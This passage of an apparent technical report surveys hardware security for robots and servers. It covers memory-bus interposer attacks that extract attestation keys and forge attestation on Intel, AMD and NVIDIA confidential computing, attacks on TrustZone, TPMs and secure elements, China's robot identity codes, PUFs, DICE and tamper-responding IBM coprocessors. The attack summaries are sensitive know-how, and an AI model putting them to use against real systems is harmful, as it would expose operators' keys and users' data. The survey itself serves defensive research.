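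The attackers placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. They also controlled the server's operating system, which secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces the problem to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same memory address always has the same encrypted form until the key changes.

**WireTap and TEE.fail**, both from a group led by Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only read the memory traffic. To sign something, the processor uses a secret one-time number and looks up a table entry for each small piece of it. Suppose the table has four entries, for the pieces 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the attacker has learned that their encrypted forms are A, B, C and D. If the processor then uses C, A and D, the attacker can tell, without decrypting anything, that the one-time number begins 10 00 11.

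In the elliptic-curve signatures that Intel uses for attestation, the one-time number is enough to calculate the permanent key:

**private key = (s × k − h) ÷ r (mod n)**

Here k is the one-time number, r and s are the two halves of the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues obtained an Intel attestation key by observing only one signature. The key came from a server with the status "UpToDate", so a remote customer had no reason to distrust that server.

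The researchers could use this key to sign reports for software running with no protection. According to the WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), an attacker can "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

The forged reports also defeated NVIDIA Confidential Computing, which protects AI work on graphics processors. The researchers presented an attestation from another computer's NVIDIA processor as their own and ran the work unprotected. They did not need to extract a key from the NVIDIA chip, because the service they attacked relied on the Intel processor to report correctly which graphics processor it was using. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest servers.

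Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts, so start-up checks pass. The interposer then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. According to Intel (2025), this let the researchers read and change memory protected by SGX.

| Attack | Technologies affected | Memory type | Cost of hardware | Result |
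|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | Protected memory readable and changeable |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key extracted |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA Confidential Computing | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys extracted, attestation forged |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Memory writes suppressed, TDX attestation forged |

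The attacks cost surprisingly little. Earlier research had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand laboratory equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They consider the attack within reach of hobbyists.

### The makers' answer

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but both consider the attacks outside the threat model. Intel points to a 2021 paper in which it said that this encryption offers only limited protection against physical attackers, and it does not plan to list the 2025 findings as vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix either.

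A repair would be difficult in any case, because Intel cannot change the encryption circuit with an update, Chuang and colleagues report. The version of SGX in older personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encrypted data changed with every write, but it could protect only up to 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up this stronger scheme so that it could protect up to a terabyte on servers. Its newer processors have an optional integrity mode that helps against Battering RAM.

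### DDRop and the software attacks of 2026

Battering RAM's trick with addresses does not work on the newer DDR5 memory, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another attack that does. Its interposer drops selected writes, leaving the old data in memory. The processor cannot detect the dropped writes or tell that the data is out of date, because the old data still decrypts correctly.

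The researchers used this to forge attestation on Intel TDX. They started a virtual machine containing software they had chosen, then replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted virtual machine. The server signed the false record with its genuine key. In the warehouse example, the register would read 12 while the robot ran the altered bootloader.

They could also switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory. Each attempt worked half the time. Afterwards they restored the original data, so the victim's attestation did not change. TDX's optional integrity mode prevents the debug attack but not the forged attestation.

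The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, whereas DDRop's runs at full speed. An attacker can install it in a few minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software. The DDRop team has published its designs.

Other attacks use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software can be used to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its attestation keys. The attacker first takes over the chip's security processor, then exploits weak access control on the fuses. *Mior* (2026) describes how software that controls an AMD server can redirect the security processor's memory traffic to another device during start-up, which leaves protections switched off and lets the attacker forge attestation reports.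 Both attacks require control of the server's own software, but they undermine the idea that a locked room is sufficient protection.

### Robots have no locked room

A cloud company can reasonably tell its customers that strangers don't get near its servers, though De Meulemeester and colleagues list ways an attacker might gain access, including a dishonest technician, tampering during delivery, or a government order. Someone who steals a robot, or an owner who wants to run forbidden software on one, already has the hardware and can work on it undisturbed for weeks.

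Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that accepted any server with a valid attestation, wherever it was. These networks relied on the enclave because they did not trust the person running the server. The networks have since begun to require proof that the server is in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific processors on a list.

Sakurai proposes a general version of this remedy. The organisation that guards a machine signs a certificate for its processor's identification number, and a remote customer checks the certificate along with the attestation. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. However, Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines. If a delivery robot were stolen, its certificate would still show that it belonged to the delivery company. The company could revoke the certificate once it noticed the theft.

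Accepting only the keys of individually listed robots would at least limit the damage from a stolen key, because the thief can impersonate only one robot until the operator removes it from the list. If the operator accepts any genuine chip, one stolen key might let an attacker enrol any number of fake robots.

Chip makers can include physical protection when they expect customers to need it. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its Versal Gen 2 chips. Courdesses attacked the RP2350 through its back with a laser. The Versal chips are programmable chips for equipment makers, and AMD has not extended this protection to its server memory. A robot maker could also put the whole computer in an enclosure that detects when it is opened, as makers of bank equipment do.

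### TrustZone, TPMs and secure elements

The 2025 interposers would not fit most robots. They plug into the slots of server memory modules, whereas a Jetson's memory is soldered in place. An attacker would have to remove a memory chip and build an adapter underneath it, which is possible but much harder. But Arm does not require chip makers to encrypt the memory that TrustZone uses. If a robot's chip leaves that memory unencrypted, an attacker who tapped it could read the secrets directly.

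The attacks apply to servers that robots depend on. If a humanoid sends its camera images to an AI model in a protected virtual machine, whoever runs the server may be able to see them.

Robot makers have three common alternatives to a server enclave, which differ mainly in what they can see and do.

| | TrustZone | TPM | Secure element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Part of the main processor | Separate chip, or firmware inside a processor | Separate chip |
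| Holds the robot's identity key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks motor commands | Yes, within time limits | No | Rarely practical |
| Records the start-up software | If the maker adds this | Yes | If the maker adds this |
| Attack described below | CLKSCREW (2017) | TPM-Fail (2019) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
| Access the attack needed | Control of the operating system | A login, or a fast network connection | The opened device |

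TrustZone divides an Arm processor into a normal part, which runs Linux, and a protected part, whose memory Linux cannot read. The Jetson software that derives the disk passphrase runs in the protected part. This arrangement costs little and is fast enough for some motor checks, but both parts share the same circuits.

In *CLKSCREW* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo of Columbia University exploited this sharing on a Nexus 6 phone. Linux controls the processor's speed and voltage to save power, and these settings also affect the protected part. The researchers used Linux to push the settings beyond safe limits, which caused faults in the protected part as a voltage glitch would. They extracted an encryption key and made TrustZone accept a program they had signed themselves. A remote attacker who gained root access to a robot might attempt the same attack if its chip allowed unsafe settings.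 Chip makers can prevent this with fixed limits in hardware.

A TPM records start-up measurements in the kind of register described above, but it is slow. Sakurai cites timings of about 550 milliseconds for a separate TPM to produce one signed report, which is acceptable when a robot joins a network but not inside a control loop.

*TPM-Fail* (Moghimi, Sunar, Eisenbarth and Heninger, 2019) showed that a TPM built into Intel processors and another made by STMicroelectronics took slightly longer to produce some signatures than others. The timing revealed parts of the secret one-time number used in each signature, and with enough signatures the researchers could calculate the private key. For the Intel TPM, this took 4 to 20 minutes on the computer itself and about five hours over a network. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a formal security certification. Intel fixed its TPM with a firmware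 update.

Physical attacks on TPMs are also improving. A TPM inside a processor usually saves its state in an external flash chip, and protected counters are supposed to reveal if someone restores an old copy. *Hello Again* (November 2026) describes an interposer for this chip that defeats the counters on Intel and AMD systems. The paper applies the method to guessing a Windows laptop's PIN, where restoring an earlier state can erase the record of wrong guesses. On AMD systems, the method works even if the flash chip has no flaw.

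A secure element is a small separate computer with its own memory, like the chip in a bank card. It usually has defences against faults and probing, so it is generally the hardest of the three to attack physically. But it has only the data the main processor sends it, so if an intruder controls Linux, a secure element that merely holds a key will sign whatever Linux submits.

In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed in *EUCLEAK* that an Infineon secure element leaked its key through faint electromagnetic signals. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. The attacker had to open the device and take measurements for a few minutes with equipment worth about $11,000. The weakness was in Infineon's signature software and had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 high-level certification evaluations. Owners of affected YubiKeys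 could not update them.

No single component does everything a robot needs. A maker could check motor commands in TrustZone, keep the identity key in a secure element and use a TPM for the start-up record, but this adds parts and gives an attacker more connections to tap. Enclaves remain useful despite these attacks, because without one an intruder may be able to copy the robot's identity key from an ordinary file, as Mayoral-Vilches did with a cloud key on the G1.

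### What attestation leaves out

Attestation shows which software a robot is running but not whether that software is secure. A Unitree Go2 with perfect attestation would have reported approved firmware even while Laflamme's attacks gave outsiders root access. But once Unitree had released a corrected version, an operator could have removed the old one from the approved list and kept robots off the network until their owners updated them.

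The measurement also covers only the code and settings that the robot started with, and a robot that runs for a month may have changed since. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which deals with AI chips in data centres, suggests sending challenges at random times and requiring a fast answer, or adding a hardware counter that reveals when someone swaps the firmware. These methods could detect replaced firmware between restarts, but they would be less useful against an attacker who takes over a running program without changing the stored files.

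A main computer's attestation does not cover the firmware in a knee joint's microcontroller, a lidar or a camera unless that device provides its own measurement. Data-centre servers can use SPDM, a standard from the industry group DMTF, to verify the identity of a component such as a graphics card and retrieve a report of its firmware. A robot maker could adopt SPDM, but every joint and sensor would need a protected key.

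Even then, the proof would come from the chip inside the part. Someone could keep a motor's genuine controller board and fit a weaker gearbox, or hold a picture in front of a genuine camera. The robot would pass every attestation check, but its estimate of its own strength or surroundings would be wrong.

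## China's robot identity codes: identifiers meant to be unalterable

Since May 2026, Chinese companies have been registering 29-character identity codes for their humanoid robots, and in November the industry ministry proposed codes for robots of every kind. The draft rules require a code that stays the same for the robot's life and that nobody can alter or erase. However, someone could still copy the code, so a robot can prove that a code is its own only if it also holds a secret key. Press accounts of the Chinese rules do not mention such a key.

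### The code for humanoids

On 22 May 2026, a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a registration platform for humanoids and a specification for managing them from production to disposal. In *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID*, Jiang compares a robot's identity code to a national identity number. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes the code's four parts.

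| Characters | Part | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country code | Place of origin |
| 3–6 | Enterprise code | The maker |
| 7–12 | Model code | The model and its technical features |
| 13–29 | Serial number | The individual robot |

Dong Jian of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told the newspaper Global Times in an interview that agreeing on the format was harder than designing it (Chen, 2026, *2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了*). The large makers already had their own numbering systems. The committee consulted more than 50 companies and left room in the code for their existing numbers.

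By the launch, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models, from more than 100 companies. Zhou (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, that Unitree has connected all its robots to the platform. According to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026), anyone can scan a registered robot's code with a phone to see its maker, model and production date.

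The specification also imposes duties after the sale. A maker that discovers a common defect must recall the robots and update their records. Before replacing a key part, a repairer must get authorisation from the "managing party", a term the press reports don't define. After the replacement, the repairer must bind the code to the robot again and retest it. Before recycling, someone must wipe the robot's data and cancel its registrations. Nobody may refurbish scrapped robots and sell them.

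Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a rule of "no code, no market access". But Guangming Daily reports that the specification behind this rule is only a group standard, which Chinese industry bodies issue for voluntary use, and that mandatory standards are still being prepared. Humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot* likewise describes a provincial trial of the 29-character code in which official numbering has to wait for national standards.

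### The November draft

*工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), a detailed report by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, describes MIIT's draft rules, which would cover industrial, service and special-purpose robots as well as humanoids. The new code has four parts: maker, product description, sequence number and "other". These differ slightly from the four parts of the May code.

Each robot must have its code before it leaves the factory, in at least three forms: one that people can read, one that machines can read, and one that the robot stores digitally. All three must carry the same information. The code must also be durable and difficult to replace.

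The draft normally limits the number of codes a company can request in one year to three times the number of robots it built the year before. The company can request more if it proves that it needs them. It must report each code within 20 working days of assigning it. The platform cancels any code the company has not reported by 31 January of the year after requesting it. These rules leave fewer spare codes for a dishonest employee to sell, but do not address copies of codes already in use.

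Makers would register their own serial numbers for robots sold before the rules take effect. These robots would not need new markings, so their identifiers would be only as permanent as each maker had made them.

The draft leaves the details of coding and marking to a national standard, GB/T 48541-2026. According to ITHome's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026), standards of this type are voluntary but become binding in practice once a regulation refers to them. On 7 November ITHome described the standard as still open for consultation. The public could comment on the draft rules until 5 December, so both documents may still change.

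It is also unclear how makers are supposed to prevent the stored code from being altered. Press accounts of the draft, the standard and the May specification don't mention a protected chip, a cryptographic key or any link between the code and the robot's firmware. If the final texts also omit these details, a maker might comply by saving the code in an ordinary file and labeling it permanent.

China rates the security of connected products under a separate scheme, and the identity code includes no such rating. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络安全标识管理办法* (2026) sets up a voluntary label that shows how well a product resists cyberattacks, and the China Electronics Standardization Institute handles the filings.

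### Copying a number

A printed code is the easiest to copy because anyone can photograph it. A digitally stored code is harder to copy if the robot protects its memory. Huang and colleagues found that the Unitree Go2's flash memory could be copied and rewritten over USB. On a robot like that, a thief could replace a code stored in flash with another robot's code.

One-time fuses would make the stored code much harder to change. The maker would have to lock them after writing the code, or someone could still turn zeros into ones. But locking the fuses doesn't stop a counterfeiter from burning the same code into a blank chip.

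A registry lookup would expose an invented serial number, because the registry would have no record of that robot. But if a counterfeiter copied the code from a real robot in a shopping centre, a scan of the fake would return the real robot's maker, model and production date. Scans of the same code in Beijing and Chengdu within an hour might reveal the duplication, but they would not show which robot was the copy.

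Mobile phones have had this problem for years. Each phone is supposed to have a unique identification number, the IMEI, but in 2020 police in the Indian city of Meerut reported finding more than 13,500 phones with the same IMEI.

A secret key solves the problem because the robot can prove it has the key without revealing it. For example, the maker could give a robot the private key 7 and register the matching public key, the numbers 3 and 33, alongside the robot's identity code.

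1. An inspector's phone scans the code and fetches the public key from the registry.
2. The phone sends the robot a random number, 5, as a challenge.
3. The robot calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 14.
4. The phone calculates 14³ = 2,744 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the challenge.

Suppose a counterfeiter records this exchange and builds a copy with the same printed and stored code. When an inspector scans the copy, the phone sends a new random number, 8. The genuine robot would answer 2, because 2³ = 8. The copy does not have the private key, so it repeats the recorded answer, 14. The phone again gets a remainder of 5 instead of 8 and rejects the copy.

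With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but factoring is impractical with real RSA keys. The registry needs only public keys, so someone who stole its database could not use it to build working copies. A copy could still pass the check by relaying the challenge to the genuine robot, as in the attacks on remote attestation.

The arrangement also fails if an attacker extracts the private key, so the key should be stored in a secure element. The maker would then have to pay for the chip and for a factory process that creates each key and registers it under the right code.

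### A key from the chip's own irregularities

A key stored in fuses remains there when the power is off, which gives an attacker time to look for it, as IOActive did with the RP2350. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing the key permanently by deriving it from tiny manufacturing differences each time the chip starts.

The most practical kind uses SRAM, a type of memory found in nearly every processor. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, explain how it works. Each memory cell is a balanced circuit that can hold a 0 or a 1. When the power comes on, slight differences between the cell's transistors push it towards one of the two. Most cells settle on the same value every time, and the pattern across thousands of cells differs even between chips of identical design.

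Some SRAM cells are so evenly balanced that their values can change from one start to the next. Temperature, supply voltage and ageing make more of them flip. When Guajardo and colleagues tested SRAM in programmable chips in 2007, up to about 12% of the bits changed between −20 and 80 °C, and they designed their error correction for 15%. A cryptographic key is useless if even one bit is wrong. If a chip read a 128-bit key directly from cells with a 15% error rate, it would get the whole key right about once in a billion starts.

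The chip therefore spreads each bit of the key over several cells. Suppose three cells start up as 1, 0, 1 in the factory, and the maker wants them to represent a key bit of 1. The maker writes 0 for each cell that matches the key bit and 1 for each cell that differs, and stores the result, 0, 1, 0, as helper data. Later the chip starts in a cold warehouse and the middle cell flips, so the cells read 1, 1, 1. The chip inverts the values that the helper data marks with a 1, which gives 1, 0, 1. The majority is 1, so the chip recovers the right bit.

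Three cells per bit are too few at a 15% error rate. With 33 cells for each bit of a 128-bit key, the chip would derive a wrong key about once in 7,700 starts, assuming that the cells fail independently. This takes 4,224 cells, or 528 bytes of memory. Commercial designers use more efficient codes and aim for much lower failure rates. The helper data can be stored in ordinary memory, but it can reveal something about the key if the cells are biased towards 0 or 1.

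Ageing is a particular concern in a robot that may work for 15 years. Holding the same value for a long time wears one side of a cell more than the other, which makes the cell less likely to start with that value. If a chip leaves the start-up pattern in its cells, its key gradually becomes less reliable. Designers can counter this by storing the opposite pattern after start-up, which strengthens each cell's original preference. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi cite work by Samanta and colleagues in which most cells stayed stable over a wide temperature range, but a controller mounted against a hot motor also has to cope with an unsteady power supply. If there are more errors than the error-correcting code can fix, the robot can no longer prove its identity, and the maker has to enrol it again with a new key.

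### Predicting or reproducing a PUF

Some PUFs respond to challenges directly instead of producing a key. In an arbiter PUF, an electrical signal travels along two paths at once, and the bits of the challenge set where the paths cross. The response is 1 or 0 depending on which path is faster. With 64 points where the paths can cross, there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, so nobody can record all the responses.

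In an arbiter PUF, the outcome of a race between two signals depends on a sum of small delays, which an attacker can estimate by training a learning program on examples. Rührmair and colleagues showed in 2010 that 2,555 known answers from a simulated 64-stage arbiter PUF were enough to predict new ones with 99% accuracy, after 0.13 seconds of training. They also broke several versions that combined the results of more than one race, although these took more data and time.

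An attacker with such a model can build a copy that passes inspection without reproducing the chip's physical structure. Newer designs are meant to make the relationship harder to learn. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list one by Cao and colleagues that is made of tiny wires. AI models predicted its answers with less than 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for blind guessing if each answer is a single bit. Such results apply only to the attacks the designers tried.

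An SRAM PUF avoids this kind of modelling if the chip uses the pattern only to derive a key and never reveals it. The chip then answers the inspector with an ordinary digital signature. However, in 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues used laboratory equipment to read the start-up pattern of a common microcontroller from the outside, then modified a second chip with an ion beam to produce the same pattern. "Unclonable" is therefore an overstatement, although few people would go to that expense to copy a single delivery robot.

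Because the key depends on the physical structure of the chip, damaging that structure also destroys the key, which some self-destructing chips exploit.

### Tying the identity to the firmware

A PUF key identifies the chip but not its firmware, so a reflashed robot would still pass the inspector's test. The Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) standard addresses this by mixing a hash of the firmware into the key. The design MacDonald and colleagues examined used the same principle.

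The chip starts with a unique secret, which may come from fuses or a PUF. The boot ROM hashes the bootloader, combines the hash with the secret to produce a first key, and then locks the secret until the next restart. The bootloader hashes the motion software and combines that hash with the first key to produce a second key.

In a toy version, each step adds twice the hash to the previous value and keeps the last two digits. A robot with the secret 41 and a bootloader hash of 36 gets 41 + 72 = 113, so its first key is 13. If the motion software has a hash of 22, the second key is 13 + 44 = 57.

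| Robot | Secret | Bootloader hash | First key | Motion software hash | Second key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As registered | 41 | 36 | 13 | 22 | 57 |
| With updated motion software | 41 | 36 | 13 | 25 | 63 |
| With altered bootloader | 41 | 16 | 73 | 22 | 17 |
| Another robot, same firmware | 58 | 36 | 30 | 22 | 74 |

The first key survives an update of the motion software, so a registry can use it to recognise the robot. The bootloader uses this key to sign a certificate for the second key that includes the new software's hash, so the inspector can check whether the maker has approved that version. If someone installs an altered bootloader, both keys change and the robot can no longer authenticate as the registered one. Anyone can reverse the toy calculation to find the secret, but real DICE uses a one-way function.

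DICE also helps a maker recover from a bootloader flaw. If an attacker exploits the flaw and steals the bootloader's first key, a corrected bootloader will receive a different key that the attacker doesn't have. The registry then has to accept the new key and reject the stolen one, which the attacker can still use. Every bootloader update therefore requires registering the robot's key again.

As with measured boot, an altered robot will still start and move. But an owner who installs other firmware for good reasons will lose the robot's registered identity, unless the registry accepts keys for software the maker did not approve.

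DICE needs little extra hardware, so it could suit the small controllers in a robot's joints. Google uses it in Android phones. MIIT could keep the 29-character code as a public name and require a DICE key to authenticate it, but the accounts of its draft describe no such requirement.

### The case for a registry

The Chinese committee's main argument for the codes is that they improve accountability. Its chairman, Xie Shaofeng, told Zhou that without trustworthy data recorded in real time, it is hard to tell whether a user's mistake or a defect in the robot caused an accident. An identity code lets investigators link such data to a particular machine and its maker.

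The industry association Silicon Valley Robotics made a similar case earlier in Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020), calling for licence plates on robots in public places and a database of their owners and operators. It drew on principles that a British research council first developed in 2010, which hold that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. The Chinese code identifies the maker, but a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot may need to find the operator, and a phone scan that returns only the maker, model and production date does not identify the operator.

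New ethical guidelines from China's science ministry call for prominent markers that show a machine is a robot, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). The marker would be the same on every robot, so it would help people tell a humanoid from a person but would not help them trace a particular robot.

The most immediate benefit is probably for recalls. If a batch of batteries can catch fire, the maker can use serial numbers to find the affected robots, as long as owners' details are up to date. The same records could help with a firmware flaw, but only if the registry also recorded the installed version. Attestation would be better evidence of the version than a form filled in by the maker.

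A registry could also make stolen robots harder to resell, because a buyer could check the code before paying. The Chinese committee has not made theft a central argument. A plain number would be a weak deterrent, because a thief could copy the code of a robot that nobody had reported stolen. A key in a protected chip would force the thief to replace the chip as well, or to sell the robot for parts.

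### Surveillance and central control

Published opposition to the Chinese scheme is scarce, but its supporters describe ambitions well beyond a serial number. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the platform tracks joint wear, battery condition, movement precision and the places where a robot works. The article presents the system as part of a Chinese approach that gives the state a clear view of how companies deploy AI. These records mostly concern machinery when a robot works in a factory, but in a home, data on when it moves and how hard it works could reveal when people are there.

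The Next Web also gives a commercial counterargument, that a well-documented history could reassure someone buying a used robot, much as a service record does for a car. This would not require a central platform, since the owner could keep the record and the maker could sign it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has a similar system for drones, most of which must broadcast an identifier and their position during flight. Tyler Brennan, who ran a drone-racing business, sued the agency, arguing that this amounted to warrantless surveillance. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in July 2022, reasoning that pilots generally cannot expect a drone's location in open airspace to be private, and that the broadcast does not itself name the pilot. This reasoning would apply better to a delivery robot on a pavement than to a humanoid robot in a home.

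Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute wants identity codes to keep robots "controlled" across industries and roles. Guangming Daily reports that the authorities also plan standards for electronic geofencing, which confines a machine to permitted areas. A geofencing system could use the codes to control where each robot may go, although an identifier alone cannot stop a robot. Anyone who ran or broke into that system might be able to immobilise many robots at once. Silicon Valley Robotics' proposal carries less of this risk, because a licence plate and a database of operators require no live connection to the robot.

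### Transplanted parts

A robot's parts wear out at different rates, and a repairer may combine the legs of one robot with the computer of another. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi warn that a device with authentic chips can still be compromised if someone has replaced or modified another part. If the identity key is in the main computer, moving that computer to a different body moves the registered identity with it. The rebuilt robot would pass the inspector's test, although its arms, motors and batteries might come from a robot under recall.

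The May specification tries to deal with this by requiring authorisation, a new binding and new tests after a key part is replaced. This rule relies on the repairer to report the work. A stricter design would give each important part its own key and have the registry list which parts belong together. Lai and colleagues, cited by Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, use SRAM PUFs in this way to let a car's control units identify each other.

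*民用无人驾驶航空器生产管理若干规定（征求意见稿）*, China's earlier draft production rules for civilian drones, allowed a maker to change a drone's code because of a repair if it reported the change within seven working days of finishing the work. The robot draft requires a code that never changes. This makes it easier to track one machine through its life, but somebody has to decide which part determines the robot's identity when little of the original is left.

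Keys in every part would also give the maker more power over repairs. If only the maker could authorise a new combination of parts, an independent workshop could fit a sound second-hand motor but not register it. A registry could instead let the owner approve the change and record who did the work, which would preserve evidence for accident investigations without giving the maker a veto.

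## IBM's cryptographic coprocessor: erasing keys when the case is opened

Bank staff could open the machines that hold the keys protecting card PINs, so many banks use a hardware security module (HSM), a sealed computer that erases its keys when someone breaks in. IBM has sold one as a plug-in card since the 1990s. The card destroys its secrets but leaves its circuits intact, and it has the longest commercial record of any self-destruct mechanism. IBM builds it for mainframes and servers, and much of the design would be hard to adapt for a robot.

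### The sealed card

Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the early model, the 4758, earned the world's first level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1, the first version of the US standard. IBM says the current model, the 4770, can convert more than 23,000 PINs a second.

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes how IBM protected the 4758. A dense mesh of conductive lines surrounds the electronics. The lines are non-metallic and resemble the surrounding resin in appearance and chemistry, so an attacker has trouble removing one without damaging the other. A hard metal shell covers the assembly. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) reports that on a later model, the 4765, the lines are at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive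 layer and their layout varies from card to card.

Other sensors detect extreme temperatures, abnormal voltages and radiation. The card's working memory normally loses its contents when power is lost, but Drimer and colleagues note that extreme temperatures can preserve them for seconds or minutes. An attacker might freeze the card before cutting its power, so the card treats severe cold as an attack. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* adds that solid aluminium shielding and a power filter reduce the signals that could reveal what the processor is calculating.

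### From a broken mesh to an erased key

In the security policy for the 4770, IBM (2023) describes what happens when someone drills into the card:

1. The drill breaks a line in the mesh.
2. A tamper controller detects the break. It runs on a battery when the card has no other power, and it needs no help from the card's software.
3. The controller overwrites a small memory containing the most important keys. This takes less than a millisecond.
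4. The card's flash memory still contains other private keys, but in encrypted form, and the key that would decrypt them no longer exists.
5. At the next start, the boot software cannot finish without the erased secrets, so the card never works again.

*Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, by Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001), explains that hardware has to do the erasing because software would be too slow and unreliable. The designers also could not guarantee enough power to erase the flash memory during an attack. Encrypting the flash solves this because the controller then has to destroy only the key. The 4770 uses the AES cipher, whose keys are at most 32 bytes long.

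Passive zeroization cuts the power to a memory, and active zeroization overwrites it. Drimer and colleagues warn that passive zeroization may leave traces, because a memory cell that has held the same value for years can retain an imprint of it.

The 4770 does not erase its keys at every irregularity. In milder conditions it only stops until they pass.

| Condition | Card stops temporarily | Card erases its keys |
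|---|---|---|
| Cold | Below about 0 °C | Below about −38 °C |
| Heat | Above about 83 °C | Above about 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | – | Below about 2.4 V or above about 4.2 V |
| Mesh | – | When something penetrates it |

The owner has to keep the card within narrower limits than these. IBM's data sheet allows operation at 5 to 40 °C and storage at 1 to 60 °C, and warns that the tamper sensors can permanently disable a card outside its specifications. IBM ships the card in an insulated box with gel packs. An owner who wants to erase the card's permanent keys, perhaps before selling it, has to trigger the tamper response, which leaves the card useless.

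### What level 4 demands

The lower two levels of FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, require little more than sound components, an opaque covering and tamper evidence. AMD's *Physical Security* explains how the upper two differ.

| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|

| 3 | Detection of opened covers, erasure of unprotected secrets, individually identifiable seals, and either protection or testing against extreme temperatures and voltages |
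| 4 | Detection and response across the entire enclosure, active protection against extreme temperatures and voltages, and protection against fault injection |

A maker can pass level 3 by showing in tests that extreme conditions do not make the module reveal its secrets. At level 4, the module must monitor the conditions itself and react. Immler and colleagues compared two versions of HP's Atalla module, certified at levels 3 and 4 of the previous standard, and found only one apparent difference: the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. An honest owner can therefore lose the keys more easily with a module certified at the higher level.

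The 4770 has a level 4 certificate under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST's *Certificate #4558* lists its expiry date as 21 September 2026. NIST retires certificates by age, so the date doesn't indicate whether anyone has broken the card.

### Getting the keys without opening the case

In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from a 4758 by sending it commands. They considered its physical protection good and knew of no physical attack on it.

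The 4758's banking software never released a key in readable form, but it could export one key encrypted under another. Bond and Clayton found a way to make the software use an encryption key that they could discover by trial and error. This was a key for the old DES cipher, which has 56-bit keys and therefore about 72 quadrillion possible ones. A machine that tests 33 million keys a second would need about 35 years on average to find a particular one.

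However, the card would generate many keys on request, and the attackers needed only one of them. If the card generates 16,384 keys, about one guess in 4.4 trillion matches one of them, and the same machine finds a match in about a day and a half. The attackers could use that key to make the card export its other keys in a form they could decrypt.

The search ran on a circuit board that cost about $1,000. The attackers needed about 20 minutes with the card and permission to use a sensitive command. A careful bank would divide that permission among several employees. IBM later corrected the software. Most of the attacks on Unitree's robots also used commands or network messages, and a mesh around the computer would not have detected them.

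Drimer and colleagues showed another way around an enclosure in 2008. They studied two payment terminals widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, bought online for under $20 each. Both had passed a Visa evaluation. A terminal could pass by meeting any one of four conditions, such as a cost of more than $25,000 to defeat its tamper detection. The researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of them.

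Most of the sensors worked as intended. The Ingenico had a switch that detected when the case was opened, a mesh against drilling from behind, and another mesh around its processor. Both terminals protected their own keys fairly well. But the customer's card details and PIN travelled unencrypted between the card and the terminal, along a wire the designers had not protected properly. The researchers tapped it with a bent paperclip on one model and a needle on the other. For a BBC TV programme, they recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without triggering the alarm.

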